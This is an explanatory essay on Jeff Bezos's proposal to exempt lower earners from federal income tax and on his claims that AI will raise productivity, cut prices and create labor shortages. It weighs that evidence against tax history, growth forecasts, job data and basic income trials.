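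However, an exemption alone would not end filing. Parents would still have to file to claim refundable credits, and other workers to get back any tax their employers had withheld. Congress could tell employers to stop withholding from low-paid staff, and then a single person with one job could skip the federal return. If she lived in Queens, she would still have to work out her federal adjusted gross income, because New York's state return starts from it.

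A tax cut's design also affects how long people spend filing. TaxProf Blog's *Ramamurti on the Democrats’ Ambitious, Controversial New Tax Proposals* (2026) quotes the Yale Budget Lab, which found that Booker's larger standard deduction would cut average filing time in every income group. The 2025 tax law's special deductions for tips and overtime increase it. Leddy's *Average filing time to increase under new tax act, says group* reports that the same lab expected the new law to add 1.8 hours for the lowest-earning fifth of taxpayers.

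Exempting the bottom half would also stop the government from charging income tax to people it is supporting. A single New Yorker who earns $20,000 qualifies for Medicaid and owes $390 in federal income tax, so separate agencies check her income to provide benefits and to collect tax. This is a good reason to exempt people poor enough to receive benefits, but a much weaker reason to exempt a single person earning $52,000, who gets little or no such help.

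Some experimental evidence supports Bezos's claim that zero has a special power. In 2007 the researchers Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely offered people a fine chocolate truffle for 15 cents or a Hershey's Kiss for 1 cent, and about three quarters of the buyers chose the truffle. When the truffle cost 14 cents and the Kiss was free, about seven in ten took the Kiss.

If zero is as attractive as Bezos says, some people would turn down extra work to avoid earning more than the exemption limit, even if the tax just above it were small.

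Paying no income tax might be easier to notice than a small tax cut. In 2009 Congress cut most workers' taxes by up to $400 a year and spread the cut over their paychecks. In a New York Times and CBS News poll the next year, fewer than one in ten people knew that the Obama administration had lowered taxes for most Americans. Williamson (2026) argues in *Emancipatory Taxation* that voters will not notice the new Democratic exemptions either, and calls such plans "the public finance equivalent of a payday loan". That seems too pessimistic for the Amazon worker, who would probably notice an extra $338 a month. But cutting the worker's tax by 90 percent would be nearly as noticeable.

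### Would it help people start businesses?

Bezos said that eliminating people's tax bills would give them a better chance to become "the next Steve Jobs". He offered no evidence, and studies of how money affects business creation provide only limited support for his claim.

In the closest American test, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payment is the same amount Bezos says the nurse would save. It made people more interested in starting a business but did not clearly increase the number who did. The exemption would give the Amazon worker only a third as much.

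Milo Bianchi and Matteo Bobba found that random assignment to a cash transfer program in rural Mexico made people more likely to become entrepreneurs, mainly because they could count on future payments if the business went badly. A tax exemption doesn't offer that protection, because someone whose business fails has little income and would owe little or no income tax anyway.

The exemption would also leave in place the main federal tax on a new small business, which is self-employment tax (the worker's and employer's shares of payroll tax combined). A single person who makes a $20,000 profit working for herself owes about $200 in federal income tax but over $2,800 in self-employment tax, so cutting self-employment tax would help her far more.

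### How most workers came to pay income tax

For its first three decades, the modern income tax was a tax on the well-off. In 1913 Congress exempted the first $3,000 of a single person's income, several times what an ordinary worker earned, and only about 360,000 people filed returns. Huang, Kamin and DeBot write in *Protect—and Strengthen—the Income Tax* that the tax's progressive supporters wanted it to replace tariffs, which took a larger share of income from workers than from the wealthy.

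The Second World War changed this. Congress lowered a single person's exemption to $500 in 1942, and in 1943 it required employers to withhold the tax from wages. The number of taxable returns rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. The Treasury commissioned a Disney cartoon in which Donald Duck learns that paying his income tax is patriotic.

Most workers kept paying income tax after the war, but from the 1970s Congress gradually stopped taxing many low earners and parents. It created the earned income tax credit in 1975, enlarged the standard deduction in 1986 and added the child tax credit in 1997. Republican presidents, including Ford, Reagan, George W. Bush and Trump, signed several of the laws that increased the number of people who owe no income tax.

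Many Republicans nevertheless came to see non-payment as a problem. In 2012 Mitt Romney, the party's presidential candidate, told donors in private that 47 percent of Americans would vote for President Obama "no matter what". He described them as people who depended on the government and paid no income tax. A recording became public that September, and Obama's campaign used it in advertisements.

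Romney took an estimate of the share of households that owed no income tax and treated those households as Obama voters. In exit polls, Romney won 38 percent of voters with family incomes below $50,000 and 56 percent of those aged 65 and older. Both groups include many people who owe no income tax.

Politicians in both parties now compete to exempt people from income tax. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration wanted to abolish it for anyone earning up to $150,000. Reason's *New Income Tax Proposal Is Progressive and Unworkable* objected that this would leave only 7 percent of Americans paying the tax. The tax historian Joseph Thorndike, in an article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Thorndike* (2026), complains that politicians on both sides promise an escape from the tax when they should present it as a duty citizens share.

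### The case for universal contribution

The argument that everyone should pay something usually goes like this:

1. People who pay no income tax have less reason to hold down public spending or to defend public services.
2. If most voters pay nothing, they can vote for programs that a minority has to fund.
3. Everyone should therefore pay some income tax, even if the amount is small.

Conservatives and libertarians worry about overspending. Harsanyi (2026), in *Jeff Bezos Is Right About Capitalism, Wrong About Taxes*, calls the exemption a "moral hazard", meaning people take less care over costs that others bear. Wolfe fears non-payers will vote "as if it's all monopoly money". She would be happy with a much smaller government, but thinks the current one needs a broad tax base.

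The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who wrote a book advocating universal basic income, worries instead that public services will lose support. In a post quoted by ThePrint, he said that the Nordic countries have the strongest welfare states and "tax everyone, including nurses". He thinks that a program only for the poor becomes "a poor program", and that the middle class defends the system when it has "skin in the game".

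Some American progressives agree. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a liberal advocacy group, said the race to exempt people would erode "our fiscal situation and our democracy", according to Roll Call's *Democrats float tax relief plans to home in on affordability* (2026). Sanders, by contrast, cosponsors Van Hollen's bill. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Tax Cut Plans Are Splintering Progressives* reports that his ally Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is at odds with him over such tax cuts.

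Huang and colleagues also argue that a European-style safety net would need money from the middle class as well as the rich. Taxes raise about 27 percent of GDP in the United States, compared with 35 percent in Britain and 38 percent in Germany. Their argument is a strong objection to an exemption that costs $400 billion a year, but a weak one to a version that costs $70 billion.

They also fear that one exemption will lead to another. If a household shouldn't pay income tax on its first $75,000, they ask, why should it still pay payroll tax? This fear seems reasonable, since Bezos said in his interview that the nurse should pay no taxes "at all".

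### Do people who pay nothing vote differently?

A token tax would barely change anyone's financial interest in public spending. Suppose Congress raised everyone's income tax by a tenth and divided the proceeds equally among all filers. The average filer in the bottom half would pay about $91 more and receive about $1,400, for a net gain of about $1,300. An exemption would add only $91 to that gain. If people vote purely in their financial interest, only a much heavier tax on low earners would give them a reason to oppose such spending. The case for a small universal tax therefore depends on psychology or civic duty.

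Paying other taxes may have the same psychological effect as paying income tax. An Amazon worker exempt from income tax would still pay $3,980 a year in payroll tax and see the deduction on every payslip. Zucman, in *Why do billionaires pay much less tax than the average American?*, calls it a myth that the working class pays little tax. Harsanyi's warning about voters with no "federal tax bill" doesn't apply to anyone with a job, because workers pay federal payroll tax.

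Many people who owe nothing this year pay in other years. A single parent of two who earns $52,000 gets money back through the income tax, but she would owe $4,060 on the same salary once her children had grown up. Students start work, and most retirees paid for decades. Bezos's exemption would weaken this defense of the current system, because someone who stayed in the bottom half throughout her career might never pay federal income tax.

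The United States has already had a non-paying majority, though briefly. The Tax Policy Center estimated that 61 percent of households owed no federal income tax in 2020, when unemployment was high and Congress sent out pandemic payments as tax credits. More than half also owed nothing in 2021, yet Congress let its large temporary expansion of the child tax credit expire at the end of that year. This is weak evidence against the conservative prediction, because the majority was short-lived and many people probably didn't know they owed nothing.

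The strongest evidence that paying tax changes political behavior comes from Africa. In one large Congolese city, a campaign collected property tax in neighborhoods chosen at random from a total of 356. Most residents had never faced a formal tax. The share who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. The share who took part in politics, by attending town hall meetings or submitting evaluations of the government, rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, even though doing so cost the average participant about a day's household income.

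Experiments in Uganda suggest that paying tax makes people more willing to hold leaders accountable. *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (2016) reports that taxing people's earnings in a laboratory game made them 12 percent more willing to punish a leader who misused the money, and 30 percent more willing in the group with the most experience of paying tax. People seem to resent losing money they already think of as theirs more than missing out on a benefit. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda* adds that outside observers were no more likely to punish the leader when they saw someone else taxed, which suggests that the cause was personal loss, not a general sense of fairness.

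Later experiments in Uganda found that hidden taxes, such as a value-added tax included in the price of goods, had less of this effect than direct taxes. That weakens the argument that paying sales tax is enough to give people a stake in government, but not the argument about payroll tax, which is direct and easy to see.

These results support the idea that taxpayers watch the government more closely, but they don't show that taxpayers want it to spend less. They also come from places where many people had little experience of formal taxes, whereas American workers would still pay several other taxes under Bezos's proposal. ICTD, a research center on taxation in developing countries, says it is still unclear how much the effect depends on people seeing a link between their taxes and public spending. That link is often less obvious for an income tax than for a local property tax.

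Britain is a closer comparison. By the mid-2010s, after several increases in the personal allowance, more than four in ten adults paid no income tax, up from well over a third. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of people who wanted higher taxes and more spending rose from about a third in 2010 to 60 percent in 2017, the opposite of the loss of support Bregman fears. Years of spending cuts are a more likely explanation than the one a conservative might give, that non-payers want more government, because the share of non-payers rose much less than support for higher taxes did.

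The Nordic comparison can't settle the matter, because those countries both tax nearly everyone and give benefits to nearly everyone. Bregman's remark about poor programs is about who receives benefits, and Bezos's exemption would not take benefits away from anybody. (Harsanyi also cites Denmark, but his claim that virtually every family there pays over 50 percent of its income in tax, before sales tax, is far too high. An average single worker pays a little over a third.)

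Social Security is the best American support for Bregman. Franklin Roosevelt insisted on funding it through payroll taxes because workers would then feel entitled to their pensions. With those taxes in place, he said, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". In 2025 Congress cut Medicaid, which is mainly for people on low incomes, and left Social Security pensions alone. But if payroll taxes are what protect Social Security, Bezos's exemption would not harm it, as long as the exemption covered only the income tax.

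### What voters think

No pollster appears to have asked Americans about Bezos's proposal. Polls on related questions suggest that voters dislike the income tax and have little interest in making everyone pay it.

In March 2026, 50 percent of Americans told Gallup that the income taxes they pay are unfair, up from 35 percent in 2017, according to NBC News' *Tax cuts are the hot new idea for Democrats*. An October poll commissioned by the Empire Center, a think tank that favors lower taxes, found that almost two-thirds of New York voters support ending the state income tax (Bramwell 2026, *Poll*). Abolishing a state tax for everyone is a different policy from exempting low earners from a federal one, so the poll is weak evidence of how New Yorkers would view Bezos's idea.

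The most relevant poll dates from 2022, when Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, proposed that all Americans pay some income tax so that they would have "skin in the game". YouGov's unit for Democratic clients asked registered voters to choose between his plan and two others. About 9 percent chose Scott's, almost a quarter wanted to abolish the income tax, and half preferred President Biden's plan to cut taxes for low and middle earners and raise them on the highest earners. The poll's description of Biden's plan also included more benefits, which may have made it more attractive.

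## Bezos's claims about AI, productivity, prices and jobs

Separately from his tax proposal, Bezos told struggling workers to expect help from AI. He thinks it will make the economy so productive that many couples can live on one income and employers will run short of workers. The first step of that argument is fairly well supported, because US productivity is growing at a respectable rate and AI can do far more paid work than it could a year ago. The later steps have little support so far. Consumer prices are rising faster than wages, and young people in the occupations most exposed to AI are doing worse.

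### From the bulldozer to the labor shortage

Sorkin raised the fear of AI by describing students who booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whenever he mentioned it in a commencement speech. Bezos replied that the students were afraid because smart people keep telling them AI will replace radiologists and software engineers. He thinks those people are wrong. In CNBC's transcript, he compares a software engineer to someone who has been digging out a basement with a shovel and is about to get a bulldozer. He said that code is only a way to solve problems and that people will never run out of them.

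His argument then goes like this:

1. AI lets each worker produce more.
2. Food, housing construction and other things get cheaper.
3. Many couples can afford to live on one income, so one of them stops working.
4. Employers can't find enough workers.

His one condition was that the government should not regulate AI too early. When Sorkin asked whether there would be a transition cost, Bezos talked about building permits instead.

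In October Bezos went further and told Fox News that some people would support a family by working three days a week. *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as saying that "it's going to be difficult to hire people" because families won't need two jobs.

*Jeff Bezos predicts AI could let families live on one paycheck* (Murray-Sterzel, 2026) contrasts this with the views of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft. Both spoke before the Fox interview. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Gates's view of where AI is heading is closer to Bezos's, and he has floated a two-day workweek. But in August 2026 he warned that the shift would be "one of the most turbulent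 times in human history" and that world leaders were not ready for it.

### Bezos's financial interest

Bezos would profit from rapid investment in AI and from light regulation of it. He owns around 8 percent of Amazon, according to TechRadar's *'I think those people are dead wrong'*, and Amazon plans to spend over $200 billion this year, largely on data centers. He is also co-founder and co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, which is building AI tools to help engineers design physical objects. It started with $6.2 billion in funding and by May 2026 was reportedly close to raising another $10 billion at a $38 billion valuation, according to eWeek's *Jeff Bezos* (2026).

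His rocket company, Blue Origin, also has a stake in AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had asked regulators for permission to launch nearly 52,000 satellites that can do AI computing. A recent funding round valued it at $140 billion.

Bezos's financial interest in AI does not make his forecast wrong. Amodei also runs an AI company, and his warning that AI will soon replace half of junior office workers also advertises how capable AI is. Bezos's interest is a better reason to distrust his advice on regulation than his forecast, because bad regulatory advice would harm other people more than him.

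### Are workers producing more?

Productivity here means output per hour of work. The latest quarterly figure, 3.6 percent in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), is an annualized rate, meaning the growth that would result if that quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Such rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter. A year earlier the annualized rate was 4.9 percent, but productivity had risen only 1.9 percent over the previous 12 months, according to The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*.

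The 12-month figure is a better guide. Productivity grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the Second World War, above the roughly 1.5 percent a year of 2005 to 2019, and below the 3 percent or so that the internet boom brought between 1995 and 2004.

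It is unclear how much of this comes from AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The 4.9% mystery* that Morgan Stanley called the causes of the 2025 surge an "open question". Manufacturing productivity grew at an annualized rate of only 0.3 percent in the latest quarter.

Bezos's predictions would require a great deal of growth. If two partners earn the same amount, one income can replace both only after that partner's pay has doubled, adjusted for inflation. Families that save on child care would need somewhat less. Cutting the work week from five days to three without lowering weekly pay would require a 67 percent rise in hourly pay. The table shows how long each change would take if pay rose as fast as productivity and families were content with today's standard of living.

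| Productivity growth | Three days' pay equals five days' now | One income equals two now |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% a year (past 12 months) | 25 years | 33 years |
| 3.6% a year (latest quarter, annualized) | 14 years | 20 years |

Another reason for doubt is that output per hour has already more than doubled since 1975. Over the same period, the share of couples with children in which both parents work full-time rose from 31 to 52 percent, according to Pew Research Center figures that Murray-Sterzel cites. Typical pay grew more slowly than productivity, families bought bigger houses and more health care and education, and many women took up careers that employers had once closed to them. Some families would surely choose more free time in a richer economy, but Bezos gave no reason why another doubling would produce the one-income household when the last one did not.

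### What economists expect

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) both survey them. Of the five forecasts in the table below, the lowest is from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and the highest is from Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. The forecasts from the OECD, Goldman Sachs and Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model fall in between.

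| Forecast | AI's effect on growth | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year | 0.7% |
| Arnon | about 0.15 points a year | 1.5% |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 4% to 14% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year | 16% |
| Korinek, fastest scenario | total growth of 18% a year | economy over five times as large |

These forecasts don't all measure the same thing. Acemoglu's, for example, counts only gains beyond those from using more machinery, while Arnon's is for GDP. But the forecasts differ much more in their assumptions than in their definitions.

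Acemoglu estimates that AI can profitably take over work worth about 5 percent of output. Multiplying that share by an average saving of around 15 percent gives his total of 0.7 percent. The share is low because he thinks AI learns well only when success is easy to measure, as in computing a tax return. Success is much harder to measure in diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. Korinek sees no such barrier. He thinks tasks differ only in difficulty and that AI keeps progressing to harder ones.

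The OECD and Goldman Sachs disagree more about how fast businesses will adopt AI. A program may read medical scans better than most radiologists, but a hospital still has to satisfy regulators and insurers and know who is liable for a missed tumor. Goldman Sachs expects businesses to overcome such obstacles to make a profit, as they did with electricity, although electrification took about 40 years.

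The highest forecasts also assume that AI will do research. An ordinary invention makes the economy richer once, and then growth returns to its usual rate. If AI can produce inventions, and more AI can produce them faster, growth could keep accelerating.

Even under Goldman Sachs's forecast, two-income families would not soon be able to live on one income. The forecast adds 1.5 points to underlying growth of 1.5 percent, and at 3 percent a year pay would take 23 years to double. Of these five forecasts, only Korinek's fastest scenario would double output within a decade, and in his model wages collapse unless the government redistributes income.

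Karger and colleagues surveyed economists from October 2025 to February 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their typical forecast was for the economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year, about as fast as in the decades after the Second World War.

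### The Remote Labor Index

AI's ability to do paid work has improved much faster than productivity has. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the test, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

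That weakens the lower forecasts, because several of them rely on researchers' judgments of what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do. It may also have made the survey out of date. Karger and colleagues' slow scenario includes AI handling half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day in 2030. Economists answering today might well think the faster scenarios more likely.

The index uses projects with clear instructions and a finished product. It leaves out work that depends on talking with clients or being somewhere in person, such as nursing on a hospital ward, so the 41 percent figure does not mean that AI can do 41 percent of jobs. The model also fails on most projects, so someone has to check which results are usable, and for some kinds of work checking takes nearly as long as doing the job.

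The score also can't show what happens to the freelancers. Suppose a designer completes ten projects a month and AI can do four of them well. She might hand those four to AI and take on more clients, which is the future Bezos describes. Or her clients might give the four projects to AI themselves and pay her for six. The outcome depends on how much more design work people buy when it gets cheaper, which a test of AI's ability can't measure. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it would arrive.

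### Cheaper things and general deflation

Bezos predicted "deflation of certain core" items, broke off, and then said food and housing construction would get cheaper. TechRadar and eWeek both reported this as a prediction that the prices of goods and services in general would fall. His words are ambiguous, since he also started to say something about "everything" before he mentioned food.

Some prices can fall sharply while the cost of living rises. If a family spends 5 percent of its budget on software and electronics, a 20 percent drop in those prices cuts its costs by 1 percent. If everything else goes up by 3 percent, its total costs still rise by nearly 2 percent. The Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation, so it would normally cut interest rates to stop a general fall in prices. Broad deflation could also hurt struggling families, because their debts would become harder to repay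 if wages fell along with prices.

There is no sign of general deflation yet. Private-sector wages rose 3.1 percent in the year to September 2026 but fell 0.6 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026). Consumer prices must therefore have risen about 3.7 percent.

Rent is a large part of the problem Bezos wants to solve, since the lowest-earning fifth of households spend about 40 percent of their budgets on housing. AI could speed up design and paperwork, but much of the cost of a building is materials and on-site labor. Any savings might not reach tenants either. If construction accounts for 60 percent of the price of a new home and AI cuts that cost by a fifth, the home could sell for 12 percent less. But where few lots are available, buyers would still bid against each other for the same number of homes, and the savings would go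 mostly to landowners.

Bezos made much the same point earlier in the interview, when he blamed high rents on zoning and slow permits. He wants AI to approve or reject building plans in ten seconds. That would help, since delays cost builders money. But faster decisions wouldn't change zoning rules, so a builder still couldn't put up 40 apartments on a lot zoned for one house.

Health care and child care may become more expensive for a reason the economist William Baumol described. Suppose AI doubles what programmers can produce and software companies pay them more. A nurse can still look after only about as many patients as before, but the hospital has to pay her more or risk losing her to a better-paid job, so each patient's care costs more. This would help the nurse in Queens but hurt her patients, and the labor shortage Bezos predicts would raise costs further because care needs so many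 workers.

Electricity could also cost more, because AI uses so much of it. Bezos told CNBC that energy makes up less than 15 percent of the cost of a typical data center. Data center owners can therefore pay more for power without much harm to their business, and households have to compete with them for it. New power plants would eventually ease the pressure on prices, but they take years to build.

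Food is a more plausible case. Machinery has made it far cheaper relative to wages over the past century, and AI could cut waste and delivery costs. But American farms receive about 16 cents of each dollar spent on food, and much of the rest pays people to process, move, sell and cook it. Those costs would rise if labor were scarce.

### Jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on jobs. The researchers used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then compared employment in more and less exposed occupations for each age group.

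They found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy, which counts against the most alarming forecasts. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap for young workers was 13 percent in the first version of the study, in August 2025, and has widened steadily since.

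The 19 percent is a comparison between groups, so it does not mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. If employment had grown by 10 percent in the less-exposed occupations, it would have fallen by 11 percent in the exposed ones. Much of such a fall can happen without layoffs, as companies hire fewer graduates.

Several researchers doubt that AI is the cause. *In AI-exposed jobs, only the youngest workers are losing ground* (2026) cites a New York Fed study of job postings, which found that exposed occupations had begun to decline before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It also cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no clear link between AI exposure and employment up to August 2025.

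The most serious challenge comes from Denmark. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found a similar decline among young Danish workers but concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason. They could check which employers had adopted AI, and the decline was not strongly linked to those employers. This is a more direct test than comparing occupations, but it could miss some effects, for example if companies stop hiring juniors because they expect to use AI later, or lose business to competitors that already use it.

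AI probably explains part of the American gap. The slowdown began before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause, but the gap has kept growing as AI has improved. Much of the contrary evidence also stops in 2025, before the largest jump on the Remote Labor Index.

Research on individual workers seems partly to favor Bezos. In a large study of customer support, AI raised the output of novices and less skilled workers the most, apparently by passing on the methods of the best workers, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026). But a company whose junior workers each get more done can also manage with fewer of them, so higher output per worker is compatible with fewer junior jobs.

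Bezos's comparison with the plow has the same weakness. The share of American workers in farming fell from roughly four in ten around 1900 to fewer than one in fifty now. Machines made food cheap and the country rich, and the children and grandchildren of farm workers found other jobs, but many of the farm workers themselves had a much harder time. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses from AI also come before the new jobs.

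Amazon's own statements about AI and jobs are mixed. The company has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, and Bezos told Sorkin that this was "not because of AI". But the Miami Herald's *Jeff Bezos sends a strong message to AI-worried US workers* quotes a June 2025 message in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that the company would need fewer people in some of its current jobs and more in other kinds of work. Jassy has since blamed overhiring and company culture for the cuts. Bezos may be right that AI did not cause them, but it could still cause future cuts.

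### Would there be a labor shortage?

Employers run short of labor when the number of people willing to work falls faster than the number of workers they need. Bezos explained why fewer people might be willing to work but ignored how AI would affect the number of workers employers need. For example, a company that could not find a second programmer might well buy another AI subscription instead.

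The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed do expect fewer Americans to work. In the rapid scenario, their typical forecast is that 55 percent of adults will be working or looking for work by 2050, down from about 62 percent now. But they attribute about half of that decline to AI, and describe that half as around 10 million lost jobs. In the same scenario, they also expect unemployment to rise from about 4 percent to 6 percent, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). A labor shortage would be more likely to lower unemployment.

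They are very unsure about this. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives a range of 45.5 to 61 percent for the rapid scenario, and shows the share falling to 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is aging. A worker shortage is quite possible in that case, but it would come from retirement and AI doing too little, the reverse of what Bezos expects.

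### Who gets the gains?

Suppose a company has ten workers earning $50,000 a year each, and AI costing $40,000 a year lets eight of them do the same work. The company saves $60,000 a year. If it has strong competitors, it may have to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. If the eight workers would be hard to replace, they may win a raise. Otherwise the shareholders keep the savings. The other two workers gain nothing unless they find new jobs that pay as well.

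Workers seem to be getting little from recent productivity gains. Productivity rose 2.1 percent in the latest year, while private-sector wages fell after inflation. In the third quarter of 2025, when productivity surged, real hourly compensation fell at a 0.2 percent annualized rate, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). A year or two is too short to establish a trend, and inflation from other causes can hold down real wages for a while. Bargaining power may make some difference. In private industry, union members' wages rose 4.3 percent in the year to September 2026, slightly more than prices, while nonunion workers' wages rose 3 percent.

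Bezos argues that a labor shortage would push employers to raise wages. But the shortage would begin only once families were comfortable enough for one partner to stop working, so they would have to be better off before it started. Lower prices could make that possible, because a family whose bills fall can live on one income without a raise. His argument therefore depends heavily on the cost of essentials, and housing and care are among the things AI is least likely to make cheaper.

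Owning shares is the most direct way to benefit, and the poorer half of American households own only about 1 percent of the stock market. In the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed expect the richest tenth to hold 80 percent of household wealth by 2050, up from roughly 70 percent today.

Single people would gain less than couples from Bezos's vision, since they have no second earner who could stay home and could only hope for the shorter week. An entry-level Amazon worker in Queens who works 40 hours a week at $23 an hour would need about $38 an hour to earn the same in three eight-hour days.

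## If AI reduces wages: tax revenue, exemptions and basic income

Bezos's tax cut would do nothing for someone who loses a job to AI and has no other income, because that person would already owe no income tax. AI could speed up economic growth enough to pay for the cheapest version of the exemption, but the government would collect much less of the gains if they went to shareholders instead of workers.

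### The exchange about basic income

Sorkin connected AI to the tax cut by mentioning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has said that people may need a universal basic income (UBI). Bezos suggested that the government instead stop taxing the nurse. In CNBC's transcript he adds, "We don't need to give her universal income yet".

The word "yet" leaves room for a basic income later, but Bezos didn't say what would have to happen first. His answer is sensible for now, because the nurse has a job and a basic income would cost far more than a tax cut.

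But in debates about AI, people usually propose UBI for workers whose wages AI has cut or eliminated, and an exemption saves these workers less the more they lose. It would save the Amazon worker $4,060 in tax on her pay of $52,000. If her pay fell to $30,000, it would save her $1,420, and if she lost her job for good, it would save her nothing. The exemption would therefore help least in the future Sorkin was asking about and most if Bezos is right about a labor shortage, since nearly everyone who wanted paid work would then have it.

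### Three people compared

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a basic income of $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person. Paying it to everyone would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all federal spending except defense and interest. A flat tax of about 20 percent on all personal income would raise that much if people kept earning as much as before.

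The table shows what each policy would give to three single people without children.

| | Nurse on $75,000 | Part-time worker on $20,000 | No job and no income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for the bottom half | $0 | $390 | $0 |
| Exemption extended to the nurse | $7,670 | $390 | $0 |
| $15,000 basic income, before the new tax | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $15,000 basic income, after the new tax | about $0 | $11,000 | $15,000 |

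The nurse would gain or lose little under the basic income, because her salary is close to the average income per person (counting children), and when a flat tax funds equal checks, someone with an average income pays about as much in tax as she receives. Bezos is therefore right that a tax cut would help her more, if it covers her. The other two would gain far more from the basic income than from the tax cut.

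Someone who loses a job partway through a year would get a little from the exemption. Suppose the Amazon worker is laid off at the end of June, after earning $26,000, and collects $13,000 in unemployment benefits. Those benefits are taxable, so she would owe $2,500 for the year, which the exemption would cancel. If she had no wages or benefits the next year, the exemption would give her nothing.

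The two policies also differ greatly in scale. If Congress instead divided $70 billion, the exemption's minimum cost, equally among all Americans, each would get about $17 a month. A basic income large enough to live on would require either very large new taxes or deep cuts to existing programs. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, who found that replacing current benefits with a universal basic income would move money toward childless, nonelderly people without disabilities and toward the middle class, leaving many people who now get help worse off.

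### What happened when Americans got cash

American cities and charities have run more than 100 guaranteed income pilots, according to Shaw's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*. The most informative is the Texas and Illinois trial of $1,000 monthly payments, which Altman helped fund. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the payments raised recipients' income by 40 percent.

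*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that people who got the $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and that the share working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut back by about as much. For each dollar of cash, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents, so a family that got $12,000 a year ended up about $8,600 better off.

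Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure and did not find better jobs. Their well-being improved in the first year but then fell back to the comparison group's level. These results weaken the case for UBI as a way to change people's careers more than the case for it as income support, because recipients did spend more and few stopped working.

Vivalt and colleagues compare their trial with several smaller payments:

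| Trial | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | One to two fewer hours a week |
| Compton, California | About $450 a month for two years | Moderate fall in other income |
| Baby's First Years, four cities | $333 a month for six years | None found among mothers |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $400 a month for under a year | None found |

None of these trials took place when AI had made jobs scarce. In the Texas and Illinois trial, the share of recipients with jobs rose from 58 percent at the start, during the pandemic, to 72 percent at the end because the economy had recovered, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Permanent payments might also change behavior more than a three-year program does, and nobody in these trials had to pay the taxes that a national program would need. If AI left too few jobs, though, it would hardly matter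 that people worked two hours less.

A newer basic income trial pays $1,000 a month to people who have lost work to AI, according to Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month to people*. These recipients more closely resemble the third person in the comparison.

Cash may also be the wrong replacement for a job. Dynan and colleagues report a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work. Thirty-nine percent chose guaranteed public jobs, and 31 percent chose a monthly payment to every adult.

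### Would AI growth pay for the exemption?

When wages rise, income tax revenue rises faster. If the nurse's salary rose 10 percent after inflation, to $82,500, her federal income tax would rise 22 percent, because the whole raise would fall in the 22 percent bracket, and that rate is higher than the average rate she pays on her salary.

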